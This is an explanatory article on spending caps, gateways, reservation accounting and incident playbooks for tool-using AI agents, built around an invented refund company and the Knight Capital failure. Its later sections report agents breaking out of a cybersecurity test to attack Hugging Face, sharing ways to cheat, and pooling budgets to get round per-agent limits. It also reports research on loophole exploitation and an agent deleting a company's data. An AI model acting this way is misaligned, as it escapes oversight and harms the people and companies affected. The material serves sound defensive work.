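# Budgets, audit trails and incident playbooks for tool-using AI agents

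## How agents cause damage at scale, and where a limit can be placed

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, the software carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose the next action. This repeats until the model or a person ends the loop. Businesses let agents run code, answer customers, send payments, change databases and start other agents. In May 2026, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA), the National Security Agency and their counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom released joint guidance on adopting agents. The guidance describes agents as increasingly part of mission-critical systems (CISA, 2026).

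An agent that misreads a refund policy can repeat the mistake thousands of times in an afternoon, as can every other copy of that agent, whereas a clerk would make only some mistakes before a colleague noticed. Operators have three main controls against this. A budget is an allowance for an action, a task, a period or a group of agents, measured in a countable quantity such as money, calls, time, changed records or tokens (the fragments of text by which model providers bill). It is a hard cap if software blocks further actions once the allowance is used up, and only an alert if software notifies someone and lets the agent continue. An audit trail is a time-ordered record of what agents attempted, what the software permitted and what happened, in a form that others can check. A playbook is a procedure that people agree on before an incident, covering what triggers it, who may act, in what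 order, and when work may resume.

### From the model's output to the outside service

Suppose a company uses AI agents to issue refunds, and a customer writes in about a broken $40 kettle. The ordinary software around the model, called the harness, builds a prompt from the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), a list of available tools and the customer's message. The model replies with either text for the customer or a tool call, which is a request to an outside function. In this case, the request names the refund function and gives an order number and an amount. The tool call is only text, so no money moves until the harness runs it. The harness then adds the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in OpenAI's coding agent. The cycle ends when the model produces an ordinary message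 instead of a tool call, which may happen only after hundreds of tool calls.

People use the word "harness" loosely, as *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) acknowledges. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) has a usefully broad definition that covers which tools the model may call, when execution may stop, and budget control.

Software could block a refund at several points between the model's text and the customer's bank account. The model may also decline to request one, but this is not a dependable limit because the text it reads can change its judgement. In a prompt injection, the agent reads material such as a customer's email and wrongly treats text in it as an instruction to follow. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026) advises operators to assume that a model may obey any malicious instruction that reaches it.

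The next place to set a limit is the harness, which can reject a badly formed call, leave a tool off the list, or end the loop after a set number of steps. The defaults vary widely. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven coding agents as of July 2026. The smallest, mini-SWE-agent, has a loop of about 100 lines but still checks its step and cost limits before every query to the model. Gemini CLI stops at 100 turns by default and Hermes at 90 iterations. Pi has no turn cap or cost cut-off, which its developers document as a deliberate choice, and OpenCode has no step limit by default.

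Fifty harnesses, however carefully built, cannot enforce one total limit unless they share a count. A harness also may not control everything its agent can access. In Codex, Bolin explains, the sandbox (the fenced-off environment for running commands) covers only the built-in shell tool, and tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own guardrails.

A gateway is a service outside the agent's control that its tool or model calls must pass through, and that can refuse them. The design in *Mandato* (2026) enforces this by having tool servers accept connections only from the gateway's own cryptographic identity, so an agent cannot connect to them directly. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) also keep the credential for the outside service behind the gateway, which can permit a call, deny it, or hold it for a decision that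 the agent cannot influence. Because the refund calls of all fifty agents go through one place, one running total can cover them all. A gateway for model calls is a cruder control, which can stop an agent's loop by refusing its next query to the model.

The next place to set a limit is the credential, the key or token that the payment service requires. The service will reject any request the credential does not cover, such as a transfer to a new bank account if the key only permits refunds. This does limit the agent, but the credential usually allows more than the task needs. Millstone and colleagues give the example of an agent whose job is to summarise the issues of one engineering project but whose credential opens many projects. The outside service would accept the agent's requests to read any of them.

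Last, the payment service can apply its own rules, such as refusing a refund larger than the original charge. These checks remain necessary behind a gateway, and *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) presents gateway authorisation as an addition to them, not a replacement. When the service responds, the gateway can act again by removing records or fields before the model reads them.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes limits on agents as nested layers, from the sandbox through file and network restrictions to rate limits and budget caps. Tighter containment also reduces what the agent can do.

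### Four kinds of loss

Which layer matters most depends on how the money, or the data, would go.

Metered spending is the easiest kind of damage to limit. An agent can run up a bill for model tokens, cloud machines or paid services without doing anything wrong in any single step. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) examines agents that endlessly repeat calls, retries or hand-offs to other agents because iteration limits, retry caps or timeouts are missing or do not cover the repeating path. The prompt grows on each pass, so without caching, the total text sent to the model grows roughly with the square of the number of passes. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) collects failures of coding agents and counts 48 incidents of direct financial loss, mostly from agents that provisioned more computing resources than the job needed. A hard cap on spending suits this kind of loss very well because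 it measures the harm directly.

The refund company's problem is many small wrong actions. Each refund looks plausible and is below the maximum, but the damage comes from the total. A quantity limit caps that total but doesn't distinguish good refunds from bad ones, so bad refunds go through until the limit is reached, after which good ones are blocked too.

A quantity limit does much less against a single irreversible action. Deleting a database takes one call, which any budget above zero allows. An agent caused this kind of loss when it deleted data at the company PocketOS. Muruaga says a budget should count irreversible effects, along with compute cost and the depth to which agents may delegate to other agents, but a limit of one still allows the first deletion. A cap on the number of records changed can help if the gateway can work out the number before the call runs. Otherwise, the operator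 has to withhold the permission or require a person's approval. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* rates the damage as high or critical in nearly 60% of the reported incidents it covers. People are more likely to report a wrecked system than a harmless slip, so that share does not measure how often agents in general do serious damage.

Quantity limits handle data disclosure worse than other kinds of damage. A cap on records returned is useful because it bounds how many customers' details can leak, and an agent can retrieve every record within reach where a person would open a few. But a single record may hold a critical password, and nobody can reverse its disclosure. Permissions that are harmless separately can also cause harm in combination. Muruaga points out that an agent allowed to read confidential documents and send external email can send those documents out without exceeding either permission.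 Limits therefore have to control which fields the agent receives and whether it may still write to the outside after reading them. Some information can leak even then. When Millstone and colleagues tested their gateway, the agent in one trial inferred protected information from the row counts of filtered results.

### How much can go wrong before someone stops it

For losses that add up, an operator can calculate the worst case in advance. Exposure is the most that can be lost between the start of a fault and the moment the agents stop:

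L ≤ min(C, r × d × t) + u

Here C is the hard cap, r the number of actions per minute, d the loss per action, t the minutes until the agents stop, and u the cost of actions already under way that the cap did not count. The bound holds only if every relevant action is checked against the cap and r and d are the highest values the tools and credentials allow, not typical ones.

In an invented example, a company uses fifty agents to issue refunds. Together they normally issue 150 refunds an hour at an average of $40, which comes to $6,000 an hour. No single refund may exceed $200. A fault then makes each agent issue ten refunds a minute. If the average stays at $40, the agents pay out $20,000 a minute across 500 refunds. If people need thirty minutes to notice and stop the fault, the company loses $600,000. A hard cap of $25,000 an hour on all agents combined, a little over four times the normal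 amount, would stop the refunds after 75 seconds.

| Fault lasts (from the start of an hour) | Paid out with no cap | Paid out with a $25,000 hourly cap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 75 seconds | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| 5 minutes | $100,000 | $25,000 |
| 30 minutes | $600,000 | $25,000 |
| 8 hours | $9,600,000 | $200,000 |

These figures leave out u. Suppose the fault is worse than the company expected and every refund goes out at the $200 maximum. The uncapped loss rises to $100,000 a minute, but the cap stops the refunds after 15 seconds, so the total is still $25,000. A hard cap is attractive because the operator does not have to guess how bad the fault will be. The drawback is that customers with genuine claims also get no refunds for the rest of that hour.

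The last row of the table shows why a cap is not enough. An hourly allowance refills every hour, so a fault left unattended for eight hours overnight can use up eight allowances. Companies also need a playbook for shortening t. Its urgent part is containment, the steps that stop an incident from growing before anyone knows the cause or has repaired the damage. The minutes in t include noticing the fault, deciding who may act, and waiting for the stop to take effect. A company that decides in advance who may act does not have to settle that question while it is losing $20,000 a minute.

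The term u is easy to forget, but if each of the fifty agents has one refund in progress that the cap has not yet counted, another $2,000 goes out at the average amount, or $10,000 at the maximum. The usual remedy is reservation, in which software sets aside the most an action could cost before it starts, then corrects that amount to the actual cost (settlement). Pressing "stop" does not remove the problem. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) found that the built-in controls for pausing, cancelling or timing out a run in six widely used agent frameworks did not reliably prevent actions already under way from completing.

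The audit trail helps people notice the fault sooner, which shortens t, but it does not appear in the formula itself because a record cannot block an action. Afterwards, the company can use the record to work out which refunds were wrong and take compensating actions, which offset earlier actions that cannot be undone. Recovering a wrong payment from the customer is one example. For this, the record needs to be tamper-evident, meaning that later changes or removals are possible but detectable.

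*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) gives a formula for expected harm that does account for detection and repair. It multiplies the probability of a harmful action by its severity and its blast radius (how many accounts, records or dollars the action can reach). Severity is the size of the harm multiplied by 1 − ψ, where ψ is the chance of detecting the harm in time multiplied by the chance of repairing it once detected. If the refund company detected 90% of faults in time and could repair half of those, ψ would be 0.45 and 55% of the harm would remain.

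That formula is hard to use because an operator rarely knows the probability, which rises with the number of steps. If each of T steps has the same chance h of causing harm, the chance of at least one harmful action is 1 − (1 − h)^T. With a 1 in 10,000 chance at each step, this comes to about 63% over 10,000 steps. An operator can calculate exposure without knowing the probability, because the calculation assumes that the fault has already happened.

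### Knight Capital, 2012

All of this happened at the American securities broker Knight Capital, with ordinary trading software and no AI. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes the sequence of events. Knight consented to the order without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to trading venues until each customer's order was filled. Its servers still held code for a feature that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That feature relied on a count of executed shares to stop sending orders, but Knight moved the counting function in 2005 and did no retesting. In late July 2012, a technician installing new code missed one of eight servers. On August 1, some incoming orders carried a flag that activated the new code on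 seven servers and the old feature on the eighth, which kept sending orders for shares it had already bought or sold. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million executions covering more than 397 million shares, and Knight eventually lost over $460 million.

Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions accumulated, but had not connected the limit to anything that would block orders. The positions reached about $6.65 billion, long and short together, so at an even pace they would have passed the limit in about a second. Senior staff saw them growing on a monitoring tool that did not display the limits, produced no automatic alerts and fell behind when volume was high. Some trading groups had position limits, but these did not count outstanding orders (u in the formula). Knight already had automatic shutdowns for certain strategies of one trading group.

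From about 8:01 that morning until the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails that named the router and an error caused by the faulty installation. Nobody acted on the emails, which Knight had not designed as alerts and staff did not generally read. When it announced the settlement and a $12 million penalty, the SEC (2013) also faulted Knight for earlier reviews in which the firm had largely listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without asking what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

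Knight had no procedures for responding to this kind of incident, and in the SEC's view its technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. The technicians looked for the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which started the old feature on those servers too. In the formula's terms, Knight had no working C, and the attempted fix increased r while t was still increasing.

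## Choosing what to limit and setting the numbers

Knight Capital set its $2 million limit in dollars and applied it to one account. Before connecting any budget to anything, an operator of agents likewise chooses a unit to count and a level at which to total it. The unit can be money, tokens, model calls, tool calls, elapsed time, records changed, messages sent or agents started. The level can be a single action, a task, an agent, a day or the whole fleet.

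### What to count

Refund limits are best set in money, because the tool call contains the amount and the gateway can read it before the refund goes out. For cloud machines and model queries, the price is often known too late to do this. InfoQ (2026) reports that Amazon's activity log shows a request to start a machine within minutes, but the cost appears in the billing data a day later. An agent that starts machines in a loop can run up the whole bill before then, so the operator does better to estimate the cost by counting machines as they start and multiplying by the list price.

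A token budget tracks the model bill closely but not exactly. Providers charge for hidden reasoning, which can be 5 to 50 times as long as the visible answer, and cached text can cost a tenth of the normal rate (Khan, 2026, *Token Budgets*). Calls are easier to count than tokens, but they vary enormously in size. One bug report Khan collected describes a single call of up to 2 million tokens. In Khan's tests, limits on the number of calls let spending exceed a money budget by as much as 1,395% of the cap.

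| Unit | What it stops | What gets past it | Most useful level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Money | Large payments, steady overspending | Damage without a price, charges that arrive late | Action, fleet |
| Tokens | Growing prompts, long loops | Paid tools, one harmful call early in the run | Task |
| Model calls | Endless loops | A few enormous prompts | Task |
| Tool calls | Retries, floods of requests | One destructive call | Task, agent |
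| Elapsed time | Stalled or forgotten runs | Fast faults (500 refunds fit into a minute) | Task |
| Records changed | Bulk edits and deletions | Damage to one crucial record | Action, day |
| Messages sent | Repeated emails to customers | One email to a huge list, unless recipients count | Agent, day |
| Agents started | Runaway delegation | One agent doing harm alone | Fleet |

Most operators need several of these limits at once. AWS's guidance page *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* recommends capping tool calls even where a token budget exists, because the operator pays the outside service for each call and then pays for the tokens in the data it returns. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that defends against attackers who trick an agent into wasting tokens. The gateway keeps a running count of tokens and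 separately limits the number of model and tool calls, the duration of each call, the size of each tool result and the total running time.

An agent still needs these limits even if you tell the model its budget. In *To Call or Not to Call*, a 2026 framework for assessing tool use, most models made fewer calls when each call cost more, but still systematically exceeded the budget.

### Where to add it up

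Suppose one of the fifty agents in the invented refund company breaks and issues ten refunds a minute, worth $400 in total, while the others work normally. After about 50 minutes, the fleet reaches its $25,000 cap and all fifty agents stop. By then the broken agent has paid out about $20,000. A cap of 20 refunds an hour on each agent would have stopped the broken one after two minutes and $800, without affecting the other agents' customers.

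Per-agent caps do not replace the fleet cap, though. If all fifty agents break, each can still issue its 20 refunds, for a total of $40,000 an hour at the average amount or $200,000 at the $200 maximum. The $200 limit on a single action bounds d in the exposure formula but doesn't limit how often the action happens.

A task budget catches repetition inside one customer's case. One refund per order is a simple and strong limit, since it stops an agent from paying again after it misreads a successful payment as a failed one. A task budget works only if a retry does not count as a new task. Chen and colleagues give each subtask a single token allowance that retries and new plans cannot renew, and the agent cannot create further subtasks with their own budgets. Similarly, an agent that starts other agents should have to divide its own allowance among them. If every new agent received a fresh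 budget and started three more, five generations would turn one budget into 364.

Daily limits, which AWS recommends against sustained high use, are a weak defence against small, steady overpayments. Suppose the refund company's agents misread one clause of the policy and pay out an extra $3,000 an hour. The hourly total rises from $6,000 to $9,000, well under the hourly cap. Refunds normally total $144,000 a day, and if the record were $180,000, the company could hardly set a daily cap below $200,000. The agents would reach that cap after about 22 hours, having paid about $67,000 in wrong refunds. Checking a sample of refunds by hand would probably find the error sooner.

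Some model providers and cloud companies also offer spending caps on the customer's whole account. These caps are a good outer limit because client software cannot bypass them. But Khan notes that they cannot divide an allowance among the agents in one session or add up spending across several providers.

### What overruns have looked like so far

Khan searched the public issue trackers of 21 open-source agent projects and kept 110 entries from 2023 to April 2026. Of these, 63 are confirmed incidents, in which a user reported an actual overrun. The other 47 are weaker evidence: 28 cases where a project's maintainers acknowledged a missing or broken control, 14 requests for a budget feature and 5 borderline cases. Khan's counts by mechanism cover all 110 entries, not just the 63 incidents. The right-hand column below, which is not from Khan, matches each mechanism to the units and levels above.

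| Mechanism | Entries | Limit that bears on it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retry loops | 27 | Attempts per task |
| Poor cost visibility | 22 | None until the operator can measure spending |
| Growing prompts | 13 | Tokens per task |
| Growing storage | 13 | Size of stored data |
| No spending limit in the framework | 12 | Any hard cap |
| Delegation to many agents | 11 | One budget that parent and child agents share |
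| Provider settings silently dropped | 6 | A cap outside the framework |
| Images and other media | 6 | Tokens per call |

Khan argues that a spending cap would limit the loss in all eight groups, whatever the cause. That seems right as long as spending is recorded accurately, but the 22 entries about cost visibility involve faulty spending records.

The catalogue cannot show how common overruns are. Khan searched for projects and reports that mentioned budget failures, so the catalogue includes only cases where something had gone wrong or was missing, with no count of agents that ran without trouble. Khan also found no case of anyone preventing an overrun before a user had paid for it, but users would rarely complain about an overrun that was prevented. The search covered English-language projects with at least 1,000 GitHub stars and excluded closed platforms.

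The grouping is also uncertain. A second person sorted the entries independently and agreed only moderately with the first (a kappa of 0.44, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). They disagreed mostly about entries that involved more than one mechanism. Agreement was much higher for poor cost visibility, at 0.78, so that count is more reliable than the 27 for retry loops.

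The largest loss that Khan documented was about $2,150, reported by a single user. Other losses may have been larger, because companies seldom describe their bills on a public issue tracker. Fortune (2026) repeats a consultant's claim that an unnamed client spent half a billion dollars in one month after failing to cap employees' use of AI, though this claim is third-hand and concerns staff rather than agents. The newsletter post *Aaaand It's Gone*, citing the Financial Times, describes an Amazon project that ran up $1.8 million, 860% over its budget, in the five months before anyone noticed. Those figures imply a budget of just under $190,000, so a hard cap at twice the budget would have prevented nearly four-fifths of the bill.

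### From a tolerable loss to three thresholds

The refund company can derive its $25,000 cap by starting from the loss it could bear. All the figures here are invented.

The company's finance director decides that one fast fault may cost at most $50,000. Staff need thirty minutes to stop the agents. If the hourly allowance resets during that time, a fault could use up one allowance just before ten o'clock and another just after, so the hard cap can be at most $25,000 an hour. This assumes that the gateway also counts refunds already under way, which requires reserving the amount of each refund before issuing it. A rolling window, which always counts the last sixty minutes, would prevent the doubling and allow a cap of $50,000 for the same tolerable loss.

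The company then checks the $25,000 cap against normal use. Over the past year, refunds totaled $6,000 in a typical hour, exceeded $10,000 in one hour in a hundred, and reached $15,000 in the busiest hour, after a holiday sale. The cap would not have blocked any genuine refunds. If the busiest hour had reached $30,000, no cap could have allowed every genuine refund and kept the potential loss within the company's limit. The company would have had to raise the cap during sales and pay someone to watch, or accept a larger loss.

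An operator should measure normal use before imposing a limit, or with the limit set to alert only, because an enforced limit can distort the measurement. *ToolBottleneckBench* (2026), a test of tool-using agents, caps each model response at 1,024 tokens. Across 9,841 successful runs, the median response was 152 tokens and 99% were no longer than 476, less than half the cap. These figures may understate what agents need, because any response that hit the cap ended the run and so could not appear among the successes. The cap was tight for several of the models whose hidden reasoning counted toward it.

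Normal use also differs between kinds of work. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) includes costs for OpenAI's coding agent Codex running without a spending cap. A cap of $5 per task would have stopped one or two of 80 command-line tasks, depending on the effort setting, and the most expensive task cost $12.66. On 57 tasks in simulated everyday apps, no run cost more than $0.55, so the same cap would have been about nine times the highest cost.

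With the hard cap fixed, the refund company adds two lower thresholds.

| Threshold | Fleet total in the hour | What happens | Reached in the fleet-wide fault after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alert | $10,000 | Software notifies the person on duty | 30 seconds |
| Slowdown | $18,000 | Gateway releases at most 10 refunds a minute | 54 seconds |
| Hard cap | $25,000 | Gateway refuses all refunds | About 18 minutes |

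One hour in a hundred exceeds $10,000 without any fault, so the alert will produce about 88 false alarms a year. Staff can probably check these, since there are fewer than two a week. A much lower threshold would risk producing so many alerts that they go unread, like Knight's 97 emails.

The slowdown begins above the level of the busiest hour on record. It still allows ten refunds a minute, more than that hour's average of just over six, so customers would barely notice. During the fault, at $40 a refund, the remaining $7,000 lasts another 17.5 minutes instead of the 75 seconds it would last without a slowdown. The total loss is $25,000 either way, but the slowdown gives staff time to investigate before the hard cap stops the agents. If every bad refund is for $200, they have only 3.5 minutes.

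A slowdown does little for genuine customers during a real fault, because bad refunds take up almost all of the ten places each minute. It mainly helps when the surge comes from genuine requests. AWS draws a similar distinction, with throttling for heavy but normal traffic and cutoffs for runaway sessions.

Once the agents have used up the hard cap, they should get no new allowance until a named person approves it. The overnight fault in the earlier table cost $200,000 with an allowance that refilled automatically, but this rule would keep it within $50,000, even if the fault began just before a new hour started.

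### What a false stop costs, and how to stop tidily

Now suppose a product recall brings 1,000 genuine refund claims, worth $40,000 in total, in one hour. The agents pay 625 of them before reaching the cap, and the other 375 customers have to wait. They still get their $15,000 later, so the company's only losses from the false stop come from the delay. If 40% of these customers phone the company, at $6 a call, that costs $900. If 4% take their business elsewhere, and each was worth $120 in future profit, that costs another $1,800, bringing the total to $2,700.

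A cap of $40,000 would have avoided the $2,700 stop but raised the worst case for a fast fault from $50,000 to $80,000. Accepting an extra $30,000 loss per fault makes sense only if the company expects more than eleven such stops for every full-scale fault. Elsewhere, the comparison can easily favor a higher cap. For an agent that orders medicines for a hospital, a few hours of refusals might do more harm than many wrong orders.

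The slowdown would also help here, because it would begin 27 minutes into the recall hour and leave the person on duty 17.5 minutes to confirm that the claims are real and raise the cap for the day.

A limit can do damage if it stops an agent halfway through a job. An agent might pay a refund and then run out of tool calls before marking the order as refunded. The next agent to open the case would think the refund was still owed and pay it again. To prevent this, the operator can reserve the last few calls for finishing the job. If each case allows 20 tool calls, the harness could remove the refund function after the seventeenth and leave only the functions for marking the order, writing a handover note and notifying a person.

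The reserve needs a firm limit, or a looping agent will keep looping inside it. The recovery pool in Chen and colleagues' design is a suitable model. When a subtask runs out of tokens, ordinary token use stops, and any further attempt draws on a separate, finite pool that all subtasks share and no retry can reset. The pool is meant for resuming interrupted work, whereas the refund company only wants to close such work cleanly, but the same restrictions suit both purposes.

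### Calls for which the right number is zero

Any limit above zero would have allowed the PocketOS deletion. A cap of 100 changed records is tighter than a cap on calls, but those 100 records may be the most important ones.

The allowance for calls like this should be zero. The gateway refuses the call by default, and a person can raise the allowance to one. The approval should name the exact function and arguments, and expire after a few minutes. An approval for "database maintenance this afternoon" recreates the original problem by letting the agent choose which deletion to make.

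Human approval does not scale to ordinary work. If checking a refund takes two minutes, the company's 150 refunds an hour would occupy five people full-time, and they would soon start approving without reading. A second model can do some of the checking. The *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) describes a mode in Codex in which another model reviews tool calls that need elevated permissions before they run, and can block them or ask the user. OpenAI tested it on runs from the July 2026 incident, in which its agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In these preliminary experiments, the reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. Catching most wrong actions is a good result when each one is small and the harm comes from their total, but it isn't enough when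 a single action could delete the only copy of a database.

Narrow credentials are more dependable, because they leave no decision to get wrong. The refund agents need to read orders and add notes to them, so their database key should not allow deletion. If an agent has to delete records, a delay helps. The delete function only marks a record, and a separate job, using a key the agent does not have, removes it thirty days later. The agent must also be unable to shorten the delay or reach the backups.

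Delays work for payments and messages as well. The company could hold every refund above $100 for an hour, so that staff can cancel a mistaken one before the money is sent. A delay helps only if someone checks the held payments and messages during that time, and it cannot help with a secret that the agent has already passed on.

### Would limiting effort also reduce misconduct?

Limits on tokens save money, and OpenAI's report suggests that they might also affect how agents behave. Its cybersecurity test gave agents different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model may write for itself before it acts. Agents with higher reasoning effort were more likely to join an unsanctioned message board where agents that were supposed to be isolated shared ways to cheat.

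OpenAI also found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board were ones no model had ever solved, though such tasks made up only 22% of the test (198 of 898). An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved.

Giving an agent a smaller budget probably reduces misbehaviour per run, because a shorter run has fewer chances to go wrong even if the agent's behaviour never changes. But an operator who shortens each run and starts more of them gains very little, since ten short runs contain as many steps as one run ten times as long.

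It is also hard to separate effort from difficulty, because an agent with an impossible task keeps failing and trying again until it uses up its budget. OpenAI's chart shows how participation varied with effort, but an operator would need to see this separately for solvable and unsolvable tasks. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both independent AI safety organisations, investigated the incident on OpenAI's premises. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they found that the agents that looked for ways to cheat had usually been given an impossible task by mistake.

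*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested this more directly by comparing the same models at low and high effort on tasks they could pass by exploiting a loophole. Every model exploited loopholes more often at high effort, but the effect was weak and varied between environments. Training had a larger effect. In four pairs of open-source models, reinforcement learning for reasoning increased the rate of exploitation by between 32% and 170%.

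Some limits may make cheating more likely. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) placed deliberate loopholes in games and made the games harder step by step. Cheating rose with difficulty for most of the models and games, including the word game Wordle, where higher difficulty meant fewer guesses. However, each combination of model, game and difficulty had only ten runs, and a limit on guesses is different from a limit on reasoning.

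*Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible explanation. It describes a pattern in models' internal activity that corresponds to a task going badly. The pattern grew stronger as failures accumulated before a model cheated on difficult or impossible coding tasks. Moderately weakening it in one model, Qwen3.6-27B, reduced cheating, but when it was weakened further, the model began to read failing tests as passing. The evidence is mixed across models, since in GPT-OSS-20B the pattern distinguished runs that cheated from honest successes but not from honest failures. If repeated failure drives cheating, token count is only a rough proxy for that failure.

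The July agents also worked around their individual budgets by cooperating, so per-agent limits did not cap what the group could do. Wijk and colleagues describe an agent that passed its notes to another agent with the same task and a much larger budget, which continued the work. Other agents recruited those with little budget left for experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own tasks, reasoning that they had less to lose.

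Lower effort also reduces how much useful work an agent completes. In cybersecurity tests, AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If each doubling added five points, cutting the budget to an eighth would lower the success rate by fifteen points. That loss may be acceptable for saving seven-eighths of the tokens, but an operator should justify the cut by the saving, since there is little evidence that it prevents misconduct.

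Better evidence supports giving the agent an acceptable way to fail. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* found that letting a model give up on a task it could not complete substantially reduced, but did not eliminate, its exploitation of loopholes. An operator can combine this option with a limit on failed attempts instead of total effort. For example, a refund agent that fails to find an order in three searches should be able to hand the case to a person, even if it has seventeen of its twenty calls left.

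## Enforcing a cap so that it holds

The $25,000 cap works only if the gateway's running total is correct each time it decides whether to allow a refund. When fifty agents send requests at once, a simple counter gets the total wrong.

Suppose the agents in the invented refund company have paid out $24,800 this hour, leaving $200 under the cap, and one of them requests a $200 refund. The gateway checks the total and passes the request to the payment service, but adds the $200 to the total only when the service answers two seconds later. If four more agents request $200 each during those two seconds, the gateway reads $24,800 each time and lets them all through, so the company pays $1,000 when only $200 was left. If all fifty agents request $200 in that interval, the company pays $10,000 and ends the hour at $34,800.

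Programmers call this a race condition, an error that appears only when requests overlap. The code looks correct and passes any test that sends one request at a time.

### Reserve, act, settle

The gateway can prevent the race by taking the money out of the allowance before acting, in the same step as the check.

```
max_cost = the most this action can cost

in one indivisible step:
    if spent + reserved + max_cost > cap:
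        refuse and stop here
    reserved = reserved + max_cost
    save (request_id, max_cost, "pending")

send the action with its request_id

if the outcome is known:
    in one indivisible step:
        reserved = reserved - max_cost
        spent    = spent + actual_cost
else:
    leave max_cost in reserved
    find out what happened
```

"Indivisible" (programmers say "atomic") means that no other request can read or change the totals between the check and the reservation. A lock or a database transaction can guarantee this. In the example, the first agent's reservation brings the total to $25,000, and the gateway refuses the other forty-nine. If the payment service then rejects the refund because the customer already has the money, the actual cost is zero, so the $200 goes back into the allowance.

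A failed action can still cost money. A model provider bills for a reply even if the harness cannot use it, so Chen and colleagues' gateway settles the tokens a call consumed even if the call achieved nothing.

Many systems skip the reservation and count usage afterwards. Even a single agent can then exceed its cap, because the call that crosses the limit can be of any size. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a framework that gives each agent explicit limits on tokens, calls, time and money. A monitor adds up usage after each action and halts the agent once it exceeds a limit. In one of 50 trials, an agent with a 40,000-token budget used 56,000 before the monitor stopped it. Ye and Tan acknowledge this weakness and attribute it to model providers reporting token use only when a call is complete.

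Their best-known result is a 90% reduction in tokens on coding problems, from an average of 34,606 to 3,461. The hard cap probably contributed little to this, because the limited agents used on average only about 7% of their 50,000-token budget. They also had at most three rounds of revision instead of six, and their prompts included the remaining budget. They solved 52.9% of the problems, compared with 60.0% without limits, but with only 70 problems that difference could be due to chance.

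Khan compared reservation with the alternatives on an agent stuck in a retry loop with a two-cent cap. Three agent frameworks that limit steps or turns each overshot the cap in all 30 runs, as did two tools that add up the cost after each call. Khan's own software, which reserves the cost before each call, never overshot. The model settings made repeated runs almost identical, so 30 runs provide little more evidence than one. Khan's software also had no overruns and no wrongful refusals in a separate test of 160 runs with more varied settings, which is stronger evidence.

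Khan also describes Agent Contracts as refusing calls in advance, which is hard to reconcile with the agent that reached 56,000 tokens. Khan's tests do not settle whether it does. In one test, the cap was below the price of a single call, so both systems refused every call. Khan also had to bypass a part of the Agent Contracts package that raised an error on every trial. In a later test with a two-cent cap, both systems stayed within it. Anyone adopting Agent Contracts should add an explicit check before each call instead of relying on the monitor.

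### When nobody knows whether the refund went out

Suppose the gateway sends a $200 refund request and gets no response within thirty seconds. The payment service may have paid the customer, or it may never have received the request. If the gateway treats the refund as failed and returns the $200 to the budget, the agent will probably try again. The customer may then receive $400 while the gateway's total shows $200.

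*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system that runs agents much as an operating system runs programs. Before an outside action starts, the system records the planned action and, if the action has a usage limit, reserves the maximum. It releases the reservation if it can establish that the action never started. If the action may have started and no better measurement exists, it counts the maximum against the limit.

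After a crash, Agent libOS does not send the action again. It may request a receipt from the outside service if a developer has set up a way to do so. Zhang's design never treats a timeout, a missing reply or a dead process as evidence that nothing happened. Zhang's headline results, such as no unauthorised effects in 119 cases, cover permissions and task success but not overspending, so the case for these accounting rules rests on the reasoning behind them.

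Request IDs make the problem much easier to solve for refunds. Many payment services recognise a repeated ID and return the original result instead of paying again. The gateway can then resend a timed-out refund under the same ID, and one reservation covers both attempts. The gateway has to create the ID, because an agent that reopens the case would probably make up a new one. If the refund company builds the ID from the order number, two agents working on the same order cannot both refund it.

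Some services offer no such protection. Chen and colleagues handle interrupted work by checking the actual state of the business system, such as its order records. Their system may retry an action only if it is certain that the action did not run, so it does not retry if the outcome is unknown.

Unresolved reservations count against the allowance until they are settled. If the payment service is down for an hour and every refund times out, normal traffic ties up $6,000 of the $25,000. The company should look up pending refunds every few minutes and settle those it can. It should not release a reservation just because it is old, since the refund may have gone out.

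Retried model calls need different treatment because a provider may bill for every attempt, so it is safest to make a separate reservation for each one. Agent libOS instead reserves once per logical call and records any resends under that call. Zhang notes that its counters can therefore differ from the bill.

### Sharing an allowance with child agents

Reservations do not help if a child agent gets a fresh budget outside its parent's cap. In Agent libOS, Zhang prevents this by charging each action to the agent that takes it and to all of that agent's ancestors. Suppose a supervising agent at the refund company has $1,000 and starts ten agents with limits of $200 each. Those limits add up to $2,000, but the gateway would refuse further refunds once the ten had spent $1,000 between them. This lets the company give each agent some slack without raising the $1,000 cap.

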